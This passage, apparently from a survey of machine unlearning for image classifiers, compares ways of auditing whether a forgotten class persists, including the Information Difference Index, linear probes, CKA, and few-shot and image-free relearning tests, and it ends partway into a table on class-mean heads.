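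Those who want to go below the reference still need a target, and 0% probe accuracy is a weak one because a detector can still find forget-class images that the probe misses. Suppose an edit spreads the features of 500 forget images evenly over 99 retained classes of 500 images each. Each retained class gains about five images. The best guess for any image there is still the retained class, so a good probe never outputs the forget class and scores zero. But if the five added images sit slightly apart from the rest, a detector can pick them out. After one of Cai and colleagues' feature edits on CIFAR-100, with 20 classes forgotten, the linear probe correctly classified 0.06% of forget-class images, while a detector reached an AUC of 90.4%. They therefore define a second, stricter condition, under which a class is undetectable only if no detector of a given kind does noticeably better than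 guessing.

The disagreement is mostly about which kind of forgetting someone has asked for. If a customer only wants her photographs to have no further effect, and the extractor never trained on them, a probe score of 98.9% after refitting the head is not evidence of failure. The same score would show that the service had failed if it had promised that nobody could identify her from its features.

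## Measurements layer by layer

A forgotten class can survive in earlier layers as well as in the last features. If an operator publishes a model's weights, anyone can train a new classifier on the output of any earlier layer.

A powerful enough classifier can recognise a class from the output of any layer. The pixels already show whether a photograph contains an aeroplane, and the first layers, which respond to edges, colours and textures, discard little of that information. A large network trained on the first layer's output can therefore learn to recognise aeroplanes even if that layer was never trained on one. The relevant measure is the depth at which a class becomes easier to recognise in a network trained on it than in the reference network retrained without it. In published measurements, the two networks are nearly alike in the early layers and differ most in the last ones.

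### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues turn this comparison into one score, the Information Difference Index (IDI). They label each image $Y=1$ if it belongs to the forget class and $Y=0$ otherwise. For each layer $\ell$, they estimate the mutual information $I(Z_\ell;Y)$, which is how much the layer's output $Z_\ell$ reduces uncertainty about the label.

1. Freeze the network up to layer $\ell$.
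2. Reset the extractor's later layers to random weights and put a linear map on top, so that image $k$ produces a vector $u_k$.
3. Give each of the two labels a trainable vector, $v_0$ and $v_1$.
4. Train the reset layers, the linear map and the two vectors on batches of $K$ forget and retain images, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\,u_k\cdot v_{y_k}}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\,u_k\cdot v_{y_j}}} .$$

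The fraction compares an image's score for its own label with its average score over all the labels in the batch. If the layer's output contains no information about the label, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If one image in ten belongs to the forget class and the trained layers separate the two groups perfectly, the fraction approaches 10 for forget images and 10/9 for the others. The average logarithm then approaches 0.325, which is the entropy of the label and the most information about it that any layer could contain.

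The estimate depends on what the reset layers learn, and fewer layers are reset when the measurement is taken deeper in the network. Measuring at an early layer means retraining almost the whole network, while measuring at the last features means retraining only the linear map. Jeon and colleagues find that the estimates fall with depth, and part of that fall may come from having fewer layers to train. Comparing two networks at the same layer avoids this problem.

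The index adds up the differences from the retrained network and divides by the same sum for the original:

$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\left(I_\ell^{\text{unlearned}}-I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)}{\sum_\ell\left(I_\ell^{\text{original}}-I_\ell^{\text{retrained}}\right)} .$$

The retrained network scores 0 and the original scores 1. Head distillation also scores 1, as does every other method that trains only the head, because these methods keep the original extractor, which makes the two sums equal.

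Suppose the estimates at two layers are 0.31 and 0.29 in the original network and 0.28 and 0.20 in the retrained one, a total difference of 0.12. An unlearned network with estimates of 0.30 and 0.24 is 0.06 above the retrained network in total, so it scores 0.06/0.12, or 0.5. An unlearned network with estimates of 0.25 and 0.23 scores 0, although neither layer matches the retrained network, because it is 0.03 below at the first layer and 0.03 above at the second, and these differences cancel.

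These are the scores for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class:

| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.014 | 1.153 |
| Original, or any head-only method | 1 | 1 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.832 |
| Random label | 0.830 | 0.804 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.607 |
| Last five layers retrained | 0.528 | 1.047 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.067 |
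| Last ten layers retrained | −0.349 | 0.757 |

By this measure, SalUn and random labelling remove little from the extractor, while SCRUB comes close to retraining. A score above 1 means the forget class is easier to pick out than it was before unlearning. With 20 classes of CIFAR-100 forgotten, random labelling scored 1.207, SalUn 1.113 and Bad-T 1.211. All three train the network to treat forget images differently from other images, which may itself make them easier to pick out. A high score can therefore reflect effects of the unlearning as well as knowledge left from the original training.

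Negative scores also need careful interpretation. A ResNet-18 with random weights scored −1.281, far below a network that had properly forgotten the class, because the random network's features are poor for every class. Jeon and colleagues warn that the index should be read together with accuracy on the retained classes.

In practice, the sum covers only the last two blocks (small groups of layers) of a ResNet-18 and the last three of a ResNet-50. Before those blocks, the original and retrained networks give similar estimates. This fits the view that early layers hold general visual structure. But it is weak evidence that those layers hold no trace of the deleted images, because the nearly complete network trained above an early layer can learn the class whether that layer comes from the original or the retrained network.

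### Retraining the last five layers or the last ten

Resetting and retraining only the top layers of a network tests the effect of depth more directly, because the frozen lower layers keep whatever they learned from the forget class. A ResNet-18 has 18 main layers with weights, so retraining the last five keeps about 13 that were trained on the forget class, and retraining the last ten keeps about eight.

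The score was 0.528 with five retrained layers and −0.349 with ten. One explanation is that the layers retrained only in the second network had originally learned features specific to the forget class, which the first network's five retrained layers could still pass on. But the network with ten retrained layers was also worse in general. Its top layers trained for 14 epochs, compared with 300 for the full retraining, and its test accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 95.6%. Weaker features probably explain some of the drop below zero.

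Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the same layers on retained data without resetting them. Fine-tuning the last five layers gave 0.675 with 95.5% test accuracy, and fine-tuning the last ten gave −0.060 with 94.9%. The effect of depth is about as large as with resetting, and accuracy falls less, which gives some support to the middle-layer explanation.

No fixed number of layers is always enough. On a ResNet-50, retraining the last five layers left the score at 1.047, and retraining the last ten, only a fifth of the network, left it at 0.757, with no loss of test accuracy. The score also depends on the number of forgotten classes. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, retraining the last five layers gave 0.064 for one forgotten class but 0.807 for twenty.

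### Linear probes at every depth

A simpler way to measure a layer is to fit a linear classifier to its output. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, divide each network into five stages and average each channel of a stage's output over the whole image. They then train a logistic classifier to separate forget images from retained ones and test it on held-out images.

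To judge an unlearning method, they combine two changes at each stage into a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity}_\ell=\left(\text{AUC}^{\text{original}}_\ell-\text{AUC}^{\text{unlearned}}_\ell\right)-\left(\text{acc}^{\text{original}}_\ell-\text{acc}^{\text{unlearned}}_\ell\right).$$

The AUC measures how well a linear classifier separates forget from retained images, and retained accuracy is a linear classifier's accuracy on the retained classes. If a method lowers the AUC by 20 points and retained accuracy by 5, its selectivity is 15 points. A method that damages all classes equally has zero selectivity. Changing only the head also gives exactly zero at every stage, because it affects neither measurement.

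Hatami and colleagues removed cats and dogs from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The existing methods they tested had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity. In a similar experiment with frogs, they compared the distances between classes in the last stage with those in a retrained network. Several methods kept frogs too distinct or distorted the distances among the retained classes.

The DAMP paper treats some recognition from early layers as unsurprising, because many classes share the features there. It counts structure specific to the forget class in deep layers as a failure. DAMP, the paper's removal method, edits deep stages more strongly, partly because a fixed rule multiplies the strength by 1/5 at the first stage, 2/5 at the second and so on, regardless of the probe results. That rule is an assumption based on earlier work on transfer learning, so DAMP's edit strengths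 can't be used to measure where class knowledge sits.

Averaging over the image also makes it harder for the probe to identify classes from early stages. The first stage of the five-layer network gives the probe 64 numbers, which don't record where in the image anything appeared. The probe could be almost unable to identify a class that is easy for the much larger network that Jeon and colleagues train on the full output. Their mutual-information estimate measures whether further layers could make the class identifiable by a linear classifier, even when the probe shows that it isn't yet.

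### Comparing whole sets of features

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks represent the same images. It needs no class labels and works even when the networks have different numbers of features.

1. Compute both networks' features for the same $n$ images.
2. Subtract each network's average feature vector.
3. For each network, take the dot product of every pair of images' features. This gives an $n\times n$ table.
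4. Treat the two tables as long vectors and compute the cosine of the angle between them.

With $S$ and $T$ for the two tables, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}T_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}^2}} .$$

The score is 1 when the tables are equal up to scale. Rotating all of a network's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score.

CKA depends mostly on the directions in which features vary most, and these may not be the ones that identify a class. Suppose network P places four images at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and network Q gives the same features with the first one tripled. Their CKA is 0.78, although any linear classifier for one can be converted into an equivalent classifier for the other. Network R gives P's two features plus a third, which is 0.1 for the first and last images and −0.1 for the other two. The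 CKA between P and R is above 0.9999, but R's third feature separates the first and last images from the other two, which no linear classifier on P's features can do.

### Which layers unlearning changes

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used CKA to find which layers of a ResNet-18 change when it unlearns one class by random labelling. The network has an input layer, four groups of layers and a head. After unlearning, the first three groups stayed close to the original on forget images, with CKA of about 0.9 or more. Most of the change was in the fourth group.

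In their per-class results on CIFAR-10, the fourth group's CKA with the original averages about 0.62 after SalUn (random labelling restricted to selected weights) and 0.12 after full retraining, so SalUn changed the features much less. Some of the gap may come from training length, since the retrained networks had 40 epochs and the originals 182. On CIFAR-100 the order reverses, with about 0.42 for SalUn and 0.52 for retraining. Although SalUn changed the features more there, a linear probe still recognised 92.5% of forget-class images after SalUn, compared with 87.4% in the retrained network.

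Habbati and colleagues trace the changes to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Before unlearning began on CIFAR-10, the third and fourth groups and the head accounted for about 92% of the squared gradient for the forget images, with only about 9 percentage points coming from the third group. For retained images, the same layers accounted for about 95%. A large gradient in the late layers is therefore a general property of the trained network and doesn't show that the forget class is stored there.

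The next experiment froze the fourth group and the head, and applied random labelling only to the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, because the frozen layers were unchanged but received different inputs. A linear probe on CIFAR-10 recognised the class 96.8% of the time, compared with 98.0% after SalUn and 91.8% in retrained networks. A method can therefore suppress a class by editing layers almost anywhere in the network, so where it makes its edits is poor evidence of where the network had learned the class.

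The location did affect how tightly the class stayed clustered. On CIFAR-100, a nearest-centre test with five labelled images recognised 67.9% of forget images in the original network and 59.0% after the early-layer edit. After SalUn it recognised 25.5%, about the same as in the retrained network. An auditor who used only this test would conclude that SalUn had matched retraining, although the linear probe still recognised more of the class after SalUn than after retraining.

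### Ten retrained networks as a reference

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts have different features, so a CKA below 1 doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed. Yong and colleagues measured this variation with ten ResNet-18 networks retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class. They compared each unlearned network's last features with those of all ten, first on forget images and then on retained ones.

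| Network compared with the ten | CKA on forget images | CKA on retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained network | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SSD, which shrinks weights important to the forget data | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 |

On forget images, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.777 and 0.836. Yong and colleagues tested whether a network belongs in that range by resampling the ten references 10,000 times and counting how often its score fell outside. The extra retrained network's score fell outside 0.09% of the time. The scores of all seven unlearning methods fell outside every time, and the best was 0.630. Yong and colleagues treat the test as one-sided, so a score inside the range means only that they found no difference from retraining with this test.

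On retained images, the original network's value of 0.916 is within the range for retrained networks, 0.914 to 0.936. By this measure, training on one extra class barely changed how the network arranges the other nine.

The original model's row also applies to any method that changes only the head, because the features are the same. SCRUB scores lower than these methods on images from the forgotten classes. But a low score may be weak evidence of forgetting. UNSIR's low score, for example, came from a network so badly damaged that its accuracy on the retained classes was 27.6%.

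Yong and colleagues also compare the direction in which each network's average features moved from those of the original network. On forget images, SCRUB's shift had a cosine of 0.925 with the retrained networks' shifts, close to the 0.956 for the extra retrained network. Some agreement is automatic, because every shift subtracts the same original average. On retained images, the cosines were −0.280 for SCRUB and 0.543 for the extra retrained network, so SCRUB moved the features of the retained classes in a way that retraining does not.

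### A hundred classes of ImageNet

Most of these experiments remove one class from a small collection. Kim and colleagues removed 100 to 300 classes from a ResNet-50 and networks with two more recent architectures, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The first measurement, taken at the outputs, compared the model's accuracy with a retrained network's on four sets of images, which were the training and test images of the classes to be forgotten and of the retained classes. The score is the product of four terms, each equal to 1 minus the accuracy gap on one set. A gap of two percentage points on every set gives $0.98^4$, or about 0.92.

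When 100 random classes were removed from the ResNet-50, newer methods came closer to the retrained network on this score. CKA gave a different ranking, and every unlearned network was more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Kim and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the methods either ruin the features or mainly change the classifier.

An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while the retrained one starts from scratch, so the unlearned network is likely to be more similar to the original than the retrained one is, even if unlearning works. Comparing several retrained networks with each other, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison, would show how much of the distance between the unlearned and retrained networks comes from their different starting weights.

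Kim and colleagues also argue that removing random classes is a weak test, because related classes stay in the training data and keep similar features useful. They propose removing the classes most similar to those of a later task, such as recognising household and office objects. They then label each image in that task by a vote among its nearest neighbours in feature space. A network retrained without the similar classes should have noticeably different features for the task, so an unlearning method has more changes to reproduce. This setup is close to last-layer transfer, where the later task depends entirely on what the extractor has already learned.

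### Why SCRUB passes one test and fails another

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, SCRUB almost matches retraining on the Information Difference Index, at −0.056, but is far from it on CKA, at 0.517. The two measures respond to different things, and the results come from separately trained networks with different settings, so the networks may also account for some of the disagreement.

The index depends on how well a trained classifier can tell forget images from retained ones, whereas CKA on forget images depends on how those images are arranged relative to one another. CKA doesn't measure how far they lie from the retained classes, because the calculation includes no retained images and subtracts the forget images' average. Moving the whole forget class to a distant part of feature space would make it trivial to separate, but its CKA with the unmoved version would still be 1.

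SCRUB could therefore have made forget images about as hard to separate as retraining does, but arranged them in a way that no retrained network would. Gao and colleagues' linear probes fit this account, since on CIFAR-10 they recognised the class about as often after SCRUB as after retraining. The index and the probes are the more relevant evidence on whether the class can still be recognised, but the CKA result shows a failure if the goal is an unlearned network that nobody can distinguish from a retrained one.

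SCRUB's good score on the index does not hold across all datasets and models. Jeon and colleagues report scores of 0.339 on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, 0.517 on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and 0.907 on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer.

Dimensional alignment, which Seo and colleagues introduced in their work on unlearning, measures how closely the main directions of variation in the features of forget images match those of retained images. A network retrained without the forget class has to represent it with features learned for other classes, so the two sets of directions align closely. The original network can have separate directions for the class, which lowers the alignment. Because the measure compares only directions of variation, a class could align well with the others and still occupy a separate region along a shared direction.

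### Extractors that never trained on the forget data

Because a last-layer model shares its extractor with the retrained reference, each of these comparisons has a fixed result:

| Measure | Result for a last-layer model |
|---|---|
| Difference in mutual information from the reference | 0 at every layer |
| Information Difference Index | 0/0, so undefined |
| Selectivity | 0 at every layer |
| CKA with the reference | 1 at every layer |
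| Dimensional alignment | The same before and after |

The index is undefined here because its denominator, which measures what the original extractor gained from the forget data, is zero. Head distillation therefore gets no score, although it scores 1 on a network that trained on the forget class.

The index may become unstable even when the original and retrained networks are only similar. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers that had been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the original and retrained networks started from the same weights. Some scores were extreme, such as −0.871 for ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and −2.662 for retraining the last ten layers on ImageNet. A small denominator would magnify modest differences into scores like these, though damage to the features could also contribute.

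The population test works only if the comparison networks were trained the same way as the audited model. Ten reruns of last-layer transfer share one extractor, so every pair has a CKA of 1. If an auditor trained ten networks from scratch on the retained images, the pretrained extractor would probably fall well outside their range, because it was trained on different data. The test would then report an inconsistency even though the model's features were never trained on the deleted images.

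If the deleted images were in the pretraining data, the comparison requires an extractor pretrained without them. Retraining one ResNet-50 on ImageNet took Jeon and colleagues about 44 hours, so ten would take more than 18 days on the same machine, and the largest extractors require far more compute. They suggest using another unlearned network as the reference when no retrained one is available. This preserves the ranking of methods but shifts the zero point. When the reference is the network whose last ten layers were retrained, SCRUB's score on CIFAR-10 rises from −0.056 to 0.217.

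Probing each layer within a single extractor still shows where a class becomes easy to recognise, which helps an operator decide which layer's output to release.

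## Relearning tests with few or no examples of the class

A linear probe trained on thousands of labelled images shows that someone could recognise a forgotten class, but not how easily. To measure this, a relearning test gives an unlearned model a few images of the class, or none, and records how much recognition returns, how long it takes, and how much accuracy the retained classes lose. Testing with so few images matters because an outsider may well have five photographs of a person who asked to be forgotten, but rarely has thousands of labelled ones.

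Fast relearning, like a high probe score, can result from either a trace of the deleted images or a good feature extractor. To tell which, the tester has to run the same test on a reference model retrained without those images.

### Rebuilding a row from five images

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) tests how much of a forgotten class can be restored with five images. The test involves no training and changes only that class's row in the head.

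1. Compute the unlearned network's features for five random images of the class and average them.
2. Scale the average to length 1 and use it as the class's new row, with a constant of zero.
3. Blend the new row with the old one, in a proportion meant to cost the retained classes no more than one point of accuracy.
4. Count how many of the forget class's training images the network now labels correctly.

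The geometry of class means explains why so few images can be enough. Measure features from the common centre of all the classes, and suppose that the forget class's mean has length 1 and each of its images lies a distance $s$ from that mean in a random direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random deviations are nearly perpendicular to the mean and to one another. The average of $k$ images is therefore off by about $s/\sqrt{k}$, and the cosine of its angle to the true mean is about

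$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/k}} .$$

For $s=1$, one image gives 0.71 and five give 0.91. With ten classes whose means are evenly spaced, a row built from the five images scores 0.91 at the forget mean and −0.10 at every other mean. Under complete neural collapse, $s$ is zero, so one image is enough. The extractor must cluster the class for this calculation to hold, but it need not have trained on it. For a scattered class with $s=3$, five images give only 0.60. If the class is split into several clusters, the average may fall outside all of them.

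Each cell in the table gives the percentage of forget images recognised after the test, then accuracy on the retained classes. Both figures are for training images, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-18.

| Network | How it unlearns | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Does not unlearn | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Retrained reference | Never trains on the class | 58.7 / 99.9 | 44.6 / 99.8 |
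| Boundary Expand | Moves forget images into a temporary extra class, then deletes that class | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.7 |
| SalUn | Random labels, changing selected weights | 95.3 / 97.2 | 11.7 / 22.6 |
| DELETE | Imitates the original's outputs with the forget class masked | 83.8 / 99.1 | 31.7 / 93.9 |
| Random label | Random labels, changing all weights | 64.1 / 99.5 | 30.2 / 18.7 |
| Learn to Unlearn | Learns to misclassify forget images while protecting other knowledge | 22.3 / 97.1 | 11.8 / 92.2 |
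| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on forget images | 2.5 / 87.8 | 11.0 / 15.6 |

Boundary Expand reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, but relearning from five images restored the class completely. The method sends the forget images to a temporary class, so the network has to keep them clustered together. The relearning test relies on that cluster, which head-only unlearning also preserves.

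Training on five images also brought a network that had never trained on the class to 58.7% recognition. On CIFAR-10, DELETE therefore scores 25 points above this reference network, and random labelling scores only five points above it. Several of the low scores on CIFAR-100 come from networks so badly damaged that they misclassify most images of the retained classes.

Faces gave the clearest case of a network recognising classes of which it held no trace. Ha and colleagues removed 500 people from a network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of face photographs. After the test, the retrained network recognised 78.9% of these people's photographs, compared with 25.5% for DELETE. The retrained network had learned from photographs of other people which features distinguish faces.

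Ha and colleagues want to prevent recognition of the forget class as well as remove its influence, so they don't treat the retrained network as the standard. Their proposed defence, Spotter, scatters the class's features.

The size of the excess is less certain than it looks in the table. For the retrained CIFAR-10 network, the test already used the new row unblended, and retained accuracy fell by only 0.14 points, so a longer row might have recognised more images within the one-point limit. The test also scores images that the unlearned networks trained on and the retrained one did not, so some of the excess may not extend to new photographs.

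In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with test images. DELETE averaged 75.9%, close to the earlier result, but the retrained networks averaged only 10.5%. As with the linear probes, the studies differ mostly in their results for the retrained networks, which serve as the reference. Retained accuracy again fell only slightly, by 0.14 points on average, so the new row may have been too short here as well.

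A weak relearning test can also fail to restore a class that a better test restores. Ha and colleagues first fine-tuned the unlearned networks for one pass over a few forget images. This mostly failed to restore the class, and where it worked, it seriously damaged the rest of the model.

### An audit that uses no images

Dehghani and colleagues ask whether a model can recognize a forgotten class again without seeing any examples of it. The auditor needs the model's weights and must know which class was forgotten. The audit freezes the feature extractor and works entirely in feature space.

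The audit generates random feature vectors, which don't correspond to any image, and classifies them with the unlearned head. It keeps the labels of vectors that the head assigns to a retain class with high confidence. It relabels those assigned with low confidence, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, as the forget class. The audit then trains the head on both groups and checks on real test images whether the head recognises the forgotten class.

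Dehghani and colleagues use a held-out validation set to choose the best version of the new head. If that set contains real images, the audit depends on real data at that step.

The Relearning Score combines two quantities. One is the gain in forget accuracy, $R_f$, counted as zero if accuracy falls. The other is $R_r$, which is 1 minus any loss in retained accuracy. The score is their harmonic mean,

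$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

In a network retrained without aeroplanes, the audit raised accuracy on aeroplanes from 0% to 37.9% and lowered retained accuracy from 95.2% to 92.7%. This gives $R_f=0.379$ and $R_r=0.975$, for a score of 0.55. The score makes the recovery look larger than it is, because recognising a third of the forget images is enough for 0.5 when retained accuracy doesn't change.

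The excess, $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$, is the score minus the retrained network's score for the same class. Dehghani and colleagues treat a positive excess as evidence of a trace of the earlier training. They attribute a high score without an excess to ordinary relearnability.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the retrained networks averaged 0.48 over the ten classes. DELETE averaged 0.96, Bad-T 0.95, SalUn 0.82 and random labelling 0.74, and all four scored higher than the retrained networks on every class. SCRUB averaged 0.49 and scored higher on five classes, fine-tuning averaged 0.47 and scored higher on four, and NegGrad+ averaged 0.37 and scored higher on three.

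The next table covers more datasets and two transformer architectures. It shows forget accuracy after the audit, averaged over classes, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, in that order. The last column shows how many of the nine averages are higher than the retrained reference's.

| Network | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Above reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 32.7 / 46.7 / 39.4 | 12.4 / 23.3 / 84.6 | 22.4 / 28.8 / 78.2 | |
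| Bad-T | 96.2 / 97.1 / 44.2 | 97.2 / 90.6 / 98.8 | 90.7 / 94.0 / 98.4 | 9 |
| Random label | 71.6 / 81.9 / 49.6 | 98.7 / 87.3 / 97.2 | 77.0 / 96.4 / 87.2 | 9 |
| DELETE | 95.2 / 61.4 / 33.8 | 90.9 / 92.7 / 97.0 | 32.8 / 96.9 / 96.6 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8 / 64.9 / 33.6 | 70.2 / 58.7 / 86.0 | 38.0 / 58.5 / 86.4 | 8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 / 35.7 / 22.8 | 77.3 / 69.4 / 88.4 | 73.7 / 39.7 / 82.8 | 7 |
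| Learn to Unlearn | 58.9 / 77.7 / 38.0 | 28.5 / 53.9 / 84.0 | 48.1 / 44.4 / 49.1 | 6 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 / 75.0 / 35.8 | 7.1 / 41.2 / 68.8 | 25.6 / 31.0 / 63.2 | 5 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 / 69.3 / 30.6 | 21.1 / 21.8 / 53.2 | 33.1 / 2.1 / 40.0 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0 / 33.5 / 37.8 | 5.7 / 15.1 / 64.0 | 42.1 / 14.6 / 55.6 | 1 |

Deleting the forget class's row doesn't prevent this recovery. When Dehghani and colleagues replaced the row in a Bad-T network with random numbers, the audit restored 98.8% accuracy on the class, compared with 98.7% when it started from the released row.

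### Why random points can restore a class

Dehghani and colleagues give a partial mathematical explanation. Let $\bar s$ be the average of the relabelled points and $\mu_f$ the average features of real forget images. One training step of size $\eta$ on the relabelled points changes the forget class's average lead over retain class $j$ by

$$\eta\left(\bar s\cdot\mu_f+r_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ corrects for differences in the probabilities that the head gives the points. If the correction is small, the lead grows whenever the random points and the real images point in broadly the same direction.

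Their measurements suggest this is not the main reason for the high scores. The product $\bar s\cdot\mu_f$ was slightly negative for all ten Bad-T networks on CIFAR-10, although these networks were among the easiest to restore. The formula covers only one step of training and leaves out the points that keep their retain labels.

Confidence probably explains more. The Bad-T networks gave forget images an average confidence of 0.26, compared with 0.96 for correctly classified retain images. The audit trains the head to assign uncertain cases to the forget class, which in these networks means the forget images. Bad-T creates this uncertainty by training the network to match an untrained network's outputs on forget images. A high score can therefore reflect both how the method suppressed the class and what information about the class remains in the network.

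The same reasoning may explain how the audit restored about a third of recognition in retrained CIFAR-10 networks. Every test image belongs to either a retain class or the forget class, so a head that labels anything unfamiliar "aeroplane" will get many aeroplanes right, though it might also give that label to a photograph of a teapot.

Results for several forgotten classes fit this account. In networks retrained without five or ten classes of CIFAR-100, the audit recovered nothing, because recognizing an image as unfamiliar doesn't reveal which missing class it belongs to. In fine-tuned networks, it recovered 45.4% and 60.5%. The audit divides the uncertain points among the forgotten classes using the scores the old head still gives them, so part of this recovery may come from information left in the head. Dehghani and colleagues call the version for several classes more fragile.

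### Do labelled examples create the class they find?

According to Dehghani and colleagues, tests that use labelled images of the forget class "may construct a new forget class decision region" even where little of the old class remains. On this view, success with a probe or with five images doesn't prove that the model retained any of the class, but success without any examples has to come from structure already in the model.

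The objection to labelled tests is correct, because networks retrained without the class also get high probe scores. But training on relabelled random points also builds a new region for the class, even in networks that never saw it. Tests without labelled examples of the class therefore still need a retrained network for comparison.

It also makes the test less sensitive. On CIFAR-10, the audit's results for fine-tuned and retrained networks were nearly the same, 32.0% and 32.7%. Labelled linear probes averaged 92.6% on the same fine-tuned networks and 79.9% on the retrained ones, a gap of about 13 points that the audit did not detect.

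The result can also depend on the type of random point. In one Bad-T network, the usual points, which have positive and negative coordinates, restored 98.6% accuracy. Making every coordinate positive reduced this to 0.1%, with the same network and vector lengths. An audit that fails to recover a class is therefore weak evidence that the class is gone.

### Counting epochs to recovery

Relearning speed is another measure of how hard it is to recover a forgotten class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on five images of the forgotten class until the networks recognised at least 90% of its test images.

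| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retained accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D, which targets the features | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | Not reached | None |

SCRUB's row shows why epochs alone are a poor measure. Fine-tuning on aeroplanes alone pushes a network towards labelling every image "aeroplane", and a network that does this recognises all the aeroplanes. The results for SSD and POUR-D are better evidence of a trace, because these networks relearned the class sooner than the retrained ones and kept more accuracy on the other classes. But each was run only three times, and one POUR-D run never reached the threshold.

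Relearning speed also depends on how strongly the head suppresses the class. In the three-class example, subtracting 3 from C's constant left C 0.1 behind A, while subtracting 30 would leave it 27.1 behind. Fine-tuning would take much longer to restore C in the second model, even though both models compute the same features.

### Slightly altered images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for traces without retraining the unlearned model. They alter a forget image imperceptibly and compare the unlearned model's prediction with a retrained model's. They define residual knowledge as cases where only the unlearned model still labels the altered image correctly. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of about 0.03, they found it for more than 7% of forget images.

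Two models can disagree on examples near their decision boundaries for many reasons, including different random starts. Counting the reverse cases, where only the retrained model is right, would help show how much of the 7% is ordinary disagreement.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement is inevitable when unlearning is only approximate. The proof assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs. Its lower bound on the probability of disagreement, at the image or close to it, is never more than

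$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\epsilon}} .$$

With $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the values used in the certified-removal experiments described earlier, the theorem guarantees only about 0.03% disagreement, so the measured 7% is stronger evidence. When unlearning is exact, the bound is zero.

The measure is less informative when a whole class is forgotten. A retrained model never outputs the missing class, so every altered forget image that the unlearned model classifies correctly counts as residual knowledge. Deleting the class's row in the last layer brings that count to zero.

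### Fast relearning from a frozen extractor

If a model's extractor never trained on the deleted images, refitting the last layer without them gives a model that matches the retrained reference. Any relearning test, whether it uses five images, random points or fine-tuning, will therefore give the same results for both models, apart from chance. Even if the class returns quickly, that isn't evidence that the model retains anything from the deleted images.

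If the operator only deletes or shrinks a row of the head, these tests can give a different result from the reference, which a linear probe cannot, because these tests use the head. The prototype test keeps the head's other rows, and the source-free audit uses the head to sort the random points. When the extractor is shared, any difference must come from the head, and refitting the head removes it.

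A network retrained without a class may still need few or no examples to recognise it. Dehghani and colleagues' ViT-B/16 networks reach 89% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, so they were probably pretrained on a larger collection, possibly ImageNet, which contains the same classes. In the versions retrained without one class, five images restored 84.6% accuracy on it, and so did the audit with no images, compared with 88.0% for the original networks. If these networks did start from ImageNet features, they already had most of what they need to recognise the class before training on the new task began.

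## Attempts to remove a class from the feature extractor

When a frozen extractor separates a class well, making the class unrecognisable requires changing the features. Attempts to do this also test whether the features encode the class separately from everything else. They do if an edit can remove the class and leave the features as useful as before for other tasks, whereas if other abilities fade along with the class, they relied on the same features.

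### Class-mean heads

Most unlearning methods can reach zero forget accuracy by changing the head, so training puts little pressure on the features to change. Gao and colleagues remove this option with a class-mean head, in which each class's row is the average of its training images' features, updated as training goes on. They then run existing unlearning methods on this model. Because the forget class's row moves with its mean, training can make the classifier miss the class only by breaking up its cluster or pushing it into another class's region.

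Under this restriction, random labelling left forget accuracy at 80.7% when forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, compared with zero when it could change an ordinary head. UNSIR, which damages the class with noise and then repairs the rest, did much better. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy on the forget classes, in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
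|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
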